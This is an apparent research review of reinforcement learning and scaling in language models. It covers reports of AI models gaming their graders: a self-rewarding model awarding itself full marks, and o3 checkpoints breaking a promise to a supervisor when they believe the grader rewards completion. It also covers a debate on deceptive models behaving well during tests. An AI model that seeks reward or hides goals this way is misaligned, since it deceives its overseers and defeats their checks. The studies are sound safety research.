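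A grader that checks something outside the model limits how far this feedback can go. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed that check by letting a 2-billion-parameter chat model score its own answers, with no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but after 600 steps the models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another declared its answer complete and gave it full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would use such a grader for a serious run, but the result contrasts with pretraining, where runs with different seeds usually reach similar scores.

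### When two programs disagree about one model

Developers usually generate answers with one program, the generator, which is built for speed, and calculate updates with another, the trainer. Even with the same parameters, the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they do the arithmetic differently. The answers may also come from an older version of the model, because the trainer often updates it while the generator is still producing them. In Khatri's experiments, letting the trainer get up to eight steps ahead worked best, since it left fewer chips idle.

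The usual correction is an importance weight:

weight = trainer's probability / generator's probability

If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.25, the weight is 1.25. The generator produces the token less often than the trainer's version of the model would, so each appearance in the data counts for more.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. When two experts' routing scores are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token. The generator and trainer then run different parts of the network, and their probabilities can differ a lot. One remedy, routing replay, makes the trainer use the same experts as the generator.

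*Every Step Evolves* (Ling Team, 2025) describes this trouble in training Ring-1T, an open model with a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active per token. The team also proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between the two programs grows by at least a fixed factor with every update. If that factor were 1.01, the gap would double in about 70 updates and grow a thousandfold in about 700, so a mismatch too small to notice at the start could ruin a long run.

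Higher precision helps close the gap. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for the output layer in both programs, the projected long-run share of problems solved rose from 52% to 61%. In pretraining, the same change prevented late divergences at very high learning rates. In reinforcement learning, rounding error reduced performance considerably even in runs that hadn't collapsed.

### Weights that vary too much

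Importance weights can cause instability of their own. The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its tokens, so small errors multiply. Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and the errors in the logarithms of their weights are independent and follow a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the whole answer's weight, a batch of n answers carries about as much information as n/e^(s²) equally weighted ones. For a batch of 768, the size in most of Khatri's experiments, that gives:

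| Typical error per token | s for the whole answer | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 1% | 1 | 283 |
| 2% | 2 | 14 |

At a typical error of 2%, a few answers with huge weights determine nearly the whole update, and the next update may depend on completely different answers.

Truncated importance sampling caps the weights. The cap makes the average update slightly wrong but prevents one token from dominating it. The Ling Team's method, IcePop, instead discards any token whose weight falls outside a range, which was 0.5 to 5 for Ring-1T. With a cap of 2, chosen here for illustration, the methods would treat four tokens like this:

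| Exact weight | Truncated at 2 | IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |

IcePop argues that an extreme weight probably comes from a numerical fault, so the token isn't useful for training. It applies the test for extreme weights only to the mismatch between the two programs, and limits changes from later updates separately.

GSPO, which Chujie Zheng and others introduced in 2025, gives every token in an answer the same weight because the grader scores whole answers. To keep long answers from getting extreme weights, it uses the geometric mean of the token weights instead of their product. If 1,000 tokens each have a weight of 1.01, their product is about 21,000, but their geometric mean is still 1.01. A single token that went to the wrong expert also has little effect. If its weight is 10 and the other 999 weights are 1, the mean is only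 about 1.002.

Khatri and colleagues compared GSPO and CISPO, a form of truncated importance sampling, with the popular method DAPO. DAPO drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, whereas CISPO keeps every token and limits its weight. GSPO and CISPO had much higher projected final scores than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training.

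That comparison used a model with 8 billion parameters. Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters, was trained with IcePop on 3,840 answers per step, each up to 65,536 tokens long, and scored 93.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work at this size, but much weaker evidence that IcePop was the reason, because the team compared IcePop with truncated importance sampling on a model of only 16.8 billion parameters and also held part of Ring-1T's router fixed.

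### Answers that become too alike

A run can also go wrong while its average score is still rising. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. After more training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other:

| | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 97% |
| After | 45% | 50% |

*MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt but lowered it for many attempts, probably because training concentrates probability on fewer ways of reaching a right answer.

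This loss of variety reinforces itself, because the grader can't reward a method that the model never tries. A method that the model uses in 1% of its answers appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. At 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 2% of groups, so even an excellent method may almost never be rewarded.

One remedy is to let a token's probability rise further than it can fall before the update stops adjusting it. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to little more than 1.2% in one round, so a higher upper limit mainly helps rare tokens. Other methods reward a group of answers if at least one succeeds, which encourages the model to keep trying different approaches.

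*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can match different problems with different strategies already in the pretraining data, so training doesn't have to end with a single method for everything. More varied pretraining would then make more strategies available.

The loss of variety is also noticeable outside mathematics. Patel (2026) interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports Schulman as saying that models reuse the same themes and character names in fiction after reinforcement learning. This is an impression, not a measurement, but scoring one story at a time gives a grader no basis for penalising repetition across stories.

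### A curve with a ceiling

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can scale predictably comes from Khatri and colleagues. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, and C is the computing used so far. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited computing. C_mid is the midpoint, the amount of computing at which the run has made half its total gain. B is the steepness, and a larger B means most of the gain comes within a narrower range of computing.

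Well past the midpoint, the gap between the score and its ceiling is roughly proportional to 1/C^B. Pretraining loss approaches its floor by the same kind of power law.

Two invented recipes show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 20% with a steepness of 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 500 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 2,000:

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
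|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 8,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |

Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recipes have different performance ceilings, and that some that look best early on do worse with more compute. A developer who compared two such recipes after 1,000 GPU-hours could therefore choose the wrong one. The type of loss, the batch size and the precision of the output layer could all change the ceiling. The order of the problems, length penalties and the scaling of advantages mostly changed how quickly a run approached it.

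The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers combined the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In its longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the actual scores followed it closely. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted scores well up to 45,000. In the main comparison, ScaleRL's ceiling for the smaller model was 61%, higher than that of any established recipe they tried.

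These forecasts cover a doubling and roughly a tripling of computing within a single run. The pretraining forecast for MAI-Base-2 drew mainly on much smaller models and covered a roughly 130-fold increase. The ceiling applies only to one model trained several times on the same set of problems, so it isn't a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The larger model had a higher ceiling, but two models are too few to show how ceilings change with size.

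The curve can't predict a collapse either, because it only ever rises. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and they report close agreement with the forecasts only for stable recipes. Runs that stay stable are therefore predictable, but developers still need other ways to find out whether a run will stay stable.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. In the discussion that 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten suggested that a model may jump from solving a task 0.5% of the time to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. His suggestion has no published measurements behind it, but Michaud and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for smooth pretraining curves.

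The weights also seem to change in a regular way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the improvement in reasoning came from one part of the change in each weight matrix, which responds to a single input direction and adds to a single output direction. This part grew along a nearly straight path across 13 models and 10 training methods. Extending the path from early checkpoints sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A successful run may therefore be easier to predict than the list of possible failures suggests.

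### Siding with the grader

A model may earn its rewards because it has learned to do what its developers want or because it has learned what the grader will accept, and none of these curves shows which. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model give the same answers and get the same rewards, so training can't favour one over the other.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise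 to its supervisor.

They did this with an early and a late checkpoint from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain such a large change in the difference. The individual percentages are harder to interpret. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. Comparing the two copies largely removes that effect.

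A later checkpoint might also be better at absorbing what it reads. To check this, the researchers used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, in 14 coding tests. On average, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference, although the trend varied between tests. When the conflicting preferences in the documents came from other parties, with no grader involved, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general readiness to believe the documents therefore can't explain most of the trend.

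In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, so learning to cheat came with a much broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

The o3 checkpoints came from a single run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so these numbers don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The researchers measured an increase in siding with the grader during that one run, but their expectation that future models will do it more is a forecast.

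### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training on more kinds of task is the standard way to stop a model from relying on a narrow trick, but it may not work against reward-seeking. If a run's 10,000 updates are split across 10 environments (kinds of task, each with its own grader), a trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 chances to be rewarded. With 1,000 environments, it gets about 10. But a strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

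*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is nearly a straight line. If its slope were −1, a strategy ten times rarer at the start would need ten times as much variety to take over. The post presents this as a hypothesis.

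Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research reports experiments that support the framework across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. Researchers could use it to test the hypothesis about variety, but support for the framework is not itself evidence for that hypothesis.

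Variety should also favour good habits such as careful reasoning and checking one's work, because they are useful in almost every environment. Whether reward-seeking becomes more common than these habits depends on how common each strategy is at the start, how much extra reward it brings and how easily it carries over to new tasks.

The o3 results can't settle this because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare runs with different amounts of variety. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same amount of compute for each copy, then use the contrasting documents to see which copies side with the grader.

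## Whether larger models make more consistent mistakes

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes aren't reliably more consistent. In tests of models from 2025, errors on easy questions became more consistent as model size increased, while errors on the hardest questions mostly did not. Consistency here refers to how much a single trained model's answers vary when it gets the same question many times, not to differences between training runs.

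### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

Suppose two models answer the same four questions many times. Each question has four options, and both models are right 75% of the time. Model A always gets the same three questions right and always picks the same wrong option on the fourth. Model B gets each question right on 75% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options.

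A standard formula separates these two ways of failing:

error = bias² + variance

Each answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance from the right answer, and each wrong choice has a squared distance of 2. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

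On each question, model B's average answer is 0.75 for the right option and 0.083 for each wrong one. Its bias² is therefore 0.25² + 3 × 0.083², or 0.083, and its variance is 0.417. Over all four questions, the totals are:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| B | 75% | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 83% |

The last column is a measure from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*:

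error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation in its answers, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If model B's accuracy had improved from 40% to 80% on every question, its error-incoherence would have risen from 60% to 87%, even though its answers would have varied less.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

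Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair), and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation.

They collected at least 30 answers to every question. For MMLU and GPQA, they prompted the models with 10 different sets of example questions and took three answers with each set. They also let the Claude and OpenAI models give a probability for each option, so that a model didn't have to pick one when it was uncertain. On SWE-bench, they recorded which software tests the model's code passed or failed in each of the 30 attempts. For multiple choice, their main measure used a logarithmic error instead of the squared one above, but the squared version gave similar trends.

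In all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question at the median length. The longer half had much more incoherence, although accuracy was about the same.

The correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered errors looks solid, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes them. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that allows a model to think for longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may run long because the model is already confused. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. In that case, the pattern would come from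 the questions and not from the models.

### Easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

The difference came from variance, which fell much more slowly with model size on hard questions, while bias² fell at a similar rate in every group. Suppose bias² and variance start out equal, and a larger model halves bias² and cuts variance by 30%. Total error falls by 40%, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 58%.

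Part of the pattern may come from the measure. On hard questions, a larger model that makes a mistake occasionally rather than frequently will look more incoherent, as model B did. On easy questions, a very good model may have few errors left except where the answer key is wrong and it gives the correct answer every time. The measure would count those correct answers as bias, because Hägele and colleagues assume that all the answer keys are right.

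The results from other model families were mixed. In Google's Gemma 3, error incoherence on MMLU fell with model size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the hardest. In Llama 3, it didn't rise even in the hardest group. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

The clearest increase with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy an optimiser moving towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl was 50 times more curved in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions.

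Larger models ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The result is harder to apply to language models than it looks. These transformers always made their most likely prediction, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at one problem. The task may also make variance a larger share of the error. The optimiser they copied took steps of a fixed length, so it would have kept moving around the minimum without settling. Even a perfect copy would end up on different sides of the minimum from different starting points. Its average endpoint would be almost exactly right, so nearly all of its tiny error would count as variance.

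### Averaging several answers

Scattered errors are easier to correct than repeated ones, because averaging answers cancels the scattered errors. The researchers collected 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, while bias stayed the same.

For model B, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance per question from 0.417 to 0.013 and error-incoherence from 83% to 14%. It would change nothing for model A. Averaging is much less useful for a model that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

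### Accidents or wrong goals

A common worry about advanced AI is that a very capable system will steadily pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which would show up as bias. Hägele and colleagues read their results as evidence that failures may more closely resemble industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

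They give two reasons to expect this. A language model produces one token after another, and it won't pursue a fixed goal unless training makes it do so. Small deviations also add up over a long task unless something corrects them. They still regard consistent failures as a risk, and they argue that researchers should worry relatively more about rewards that specify the wrong goal. For example, a model that had learned to seek reward could fail in the same way every time.

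The idea goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper. For the post, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about AI because it records the impressions of only 11 people. A reply to the post also points out that an agent can look less coherent while being more goal-directed.

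RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that error-incoherence is weak evidence about a model's goals. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that the small transformers failed because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal, and that in most of the results on size, incoherence stays level or falls as models grow.

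One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, defending the paper but apologising for parts of its blog post, which the team then revised. The author argued that a model whose rare failures are mostly variance is safer than one whose failures are mostly bias, because its unwanted behaviour won't add up across copies or over time. On size, the author claimed only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, and the revised post calls the relationship "inconsistent".

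Their disagreement about deception is harder to settle. The author says that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would fail consistently, so the measure would count its errors as bias. RobertM answers that such a model would behave well during the test, so its measured errors would be ordinary mistakes. RobertM seems right about the tests in the paper, which can detect a wrong goal only if the model acts on it while answering exam questions, fixing software or describing its own behaviour.

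Another commenter noted that random behaviour can be the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, for example, is to choose at random, so variation between attempts would be a sign of competence.

In the same discussion, a commenter gave a better argument for the measure's relevance. If a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goals don't, it should competently pursue the wrong goal, and its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that scenario. The commenter thought this evidence was extremely weak, which seems fair, especially since the models tested are now well behind the best available.

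### Mistakes that larger models repeat

Some errors become more systematic as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of hindsight neglect, a test that asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. The prompt contains correct but misleading examples, and models trained with about 10^22 operations or more scored below chance. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score well below that means the model is repeating a mistake. These results date from 2023, and newer models may not share the problem.

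More recent tests have found similar patterns. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge research proposals. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model recognised 71.8% of the sound proposals and 31.0% of the weak ones, while the 35-billion-parameter model recognised 92.8% and 19.2%, so the larger model was more lenient. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that larger Qwen2.5 models were more accurate, but their bias towards popular answers did not shrink between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

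Other biases tend to fade as models get larger. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) measured how strongly models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. This bias usually fell with size in Qwen 3 and more weakly in two generations of Gemma, but it rose in DeepSeek-R1. Whether a bias grows or shrinks with size therefore depends on the bias and the model family.

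Mistakes can also be consistent within a single answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Error-incoherence would not measure this, because it compares separate attempts. A larger model could make different mistakes in each attempt and still build on its first mistake every time.

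The larger model was more reliable throughout, so the result is not as bad as the title makes it sound. On one benchmark, the rate of unsupported claims in the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from 11% to about 28%. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it rose by 14%, from 63% to about 72%.

### Whether preferences become more orderly

The main evidence that behaviour grows more consistent with scale comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

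One test looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers also gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices with

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of more capable models better. Their preferences also became more like one another's, perhaps because the models had trained on similar text. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

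Small models may answer such questions more noisily, which would make any preferences they have harder to detect. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, also argue that a formula can fit a fixed set of choices without showing that a model's values carry over to new choices. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As the outcome improves, a model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose it.

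On average, models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases. When GLM-4.5 had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator, it became less likely to choose happiness at two of the steps where the happiness increased. The models generally understood which version of an outcome was better, since they picked it 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

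| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at all three sizes, though it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The comparison by size is imperfect because smaller models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, which may make their preferences more orderly.

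The pass rate is also an imperfect measure. A model fails if there is even one small dip, but passes every time if it ignores the differences between versions, because its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices barely changed as the outcomes improved.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Three outcomes chosen at random usually differ greatly in value, so a model can rank them without a cycle and still be inconsistent about finer differences. Larger models seem to have more orderly broad preferences, but there is little evidence that size alone makes their finer preferences coherent. A model that chooses consistently also may not be able to explain or change its aims. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* found that many models' decisions in medical diagnosis had some internal coherence, but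 the models were often poor at describing their own preferences or adopting those a user gave them.

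## Predicting the next model from its pretraining loss

Developers can forecast a planned model's pretraining loss quite accurately if they keep the training method the same. Forecasting how fast the method will improve, or what a model with a given loss will be able to do, is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading laboratories, published their own loss trends in November and December 2026, which gives outsiders some evidence on both questions.

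### GPT-4's forecast of its own loss

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. The team trained smaller models with the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

loss = c + a/C^k

C is the training compute, c is the floor, and a and k are fitted numbers. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

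A small error in k matters over such a long range. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, k is about 0.18 when training is compute-optimal. If a small model's reducible loss were 1, the forecast for a model trained with 10,000 times more compute would be 0.19. If the estimate of k were 0.01 too low, the forecast would be 0.21. This 0.02 difference is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026.

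The team also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But they said some abilities were still hard to predict. On the hindsight neglect test, for example, earlier models had scored worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These predictions depended on using the same architecture, data and training methods at every model size. The formula includes compute but not time, so it can't forecast the effect of later improvements to those methods, the data or the architecture.

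### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on very large amounts of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. Pachocki therefore proposes loss as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

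The chart covers 13 base models, which are models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values, given here with what they imply. The typical probability is a geometric mean, e^−loss:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits to store 1,000 tokens |
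|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1,430 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1,310 |
| 0.76 | a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% | 1,100 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | expected next | 50% to 51% | 980 to 1,010 |

These small differences add up over a passage. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token stretch of code about 3 million (e^15) times more probable.

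Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The forecast is therefore an extrapolation from earlier falls in loss, which came with new abilities. Two months earlier, in the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

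The chart also has a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model also on the chart. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on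 how one fits the trend.

Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window would take four and a half to six months at the new rate, but about three years or more at the old rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation than the worrying possibility that AI has started to speed up AI research, and thinks METR should have included it. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied the research accumulated over that time all at once, and used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition.

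A backlog can produce a bend like this. Suppose research would lower a laboratory's loss by 0.05 a year, but for two years the laboratory can't use any of it. If it then applies the backlog and all new research over the next six months, its loss falls by 0.125, a rate of 0.25 a year. The chart would show a sharp acceleration even though research had continued at the same speed. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but it seems a sensible explanation to rule out first. If it is right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out.

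A bigger training budget would also steepen the trend. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the newer models fell on the old curve, extra compute would explain their lower loss, but if they fell below it, the training recipe must have improved.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast recipes improve. In all three, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. If 0.3 of a model's loss is reducible and k is again 0.18, a threefold better recipe would lower the loss by about 0.05 in a year. With ten times more compute as well, the loss would fall by about 0.14, close to METR's 0.156. The 0.3 is invented and k comes from other text, so this shows only that an ordinary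 rate of research and a much larger budget could be enough for a fall of that size.

### Different tokenisers give different losses

The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokeniser, and loss per token depends on how finely it splits. In this invented example, two models give the word "learning" the same probability:

| | Tokeniser A | Tokeniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | learning | learn, ing |
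| Probability of each token | 0.5 | 0.625, then 0.8 |
| Probability of the whole word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total loss | 0.69 | 0.47 + 0.22 = 0.69 |
| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Loss per character | 0.087 | 0.087 |

The second model has half the loss per token, although it predicts the word no better. The effect is smaller over a whole document but still matters. If one laboratory's model has a loss of 0.80 per token, and another's predicts the same code equally well but splits it into 25% more tokens, the second laboratory's model has a loss of 0.64 per token. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second laboratory would have to stop.

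Differences in tokenization complicate comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. As several OpenAI employees quickly replied, this is easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes the effect, and OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4 already gave its loss in bits per word.

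OpenAI has also changed its own tokeniser, roughly doubling the vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the new chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. It couldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

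Losses on different texts aren't comparable either, even after correcting for tokens, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Code that repeats the same patterns, for example, is easier to predict than a novel. A model's loss on one kind of text may not carry over to the rest, so Smith, Richardson, Dodge and others (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from 546 separate domains.

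OpenAI's choice of text could therefore matter. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code might improve more than their general ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, which is some evidence against Ord's objection. It is less certain that OpenAI's own codebase is equally representative, and OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of data. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the chart is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

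Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That would fit gw's explanation, since the curve of a company without a backlog should bend less. The companies used different test data, so the curves can't be used to tell which has the better base model.

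### What a lower loss says about ability

If loss measured ability well, test scores should also have started to rise faster in February 2026. METR found no such acceleration in two measures that combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll describes a 5 December research note in which three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

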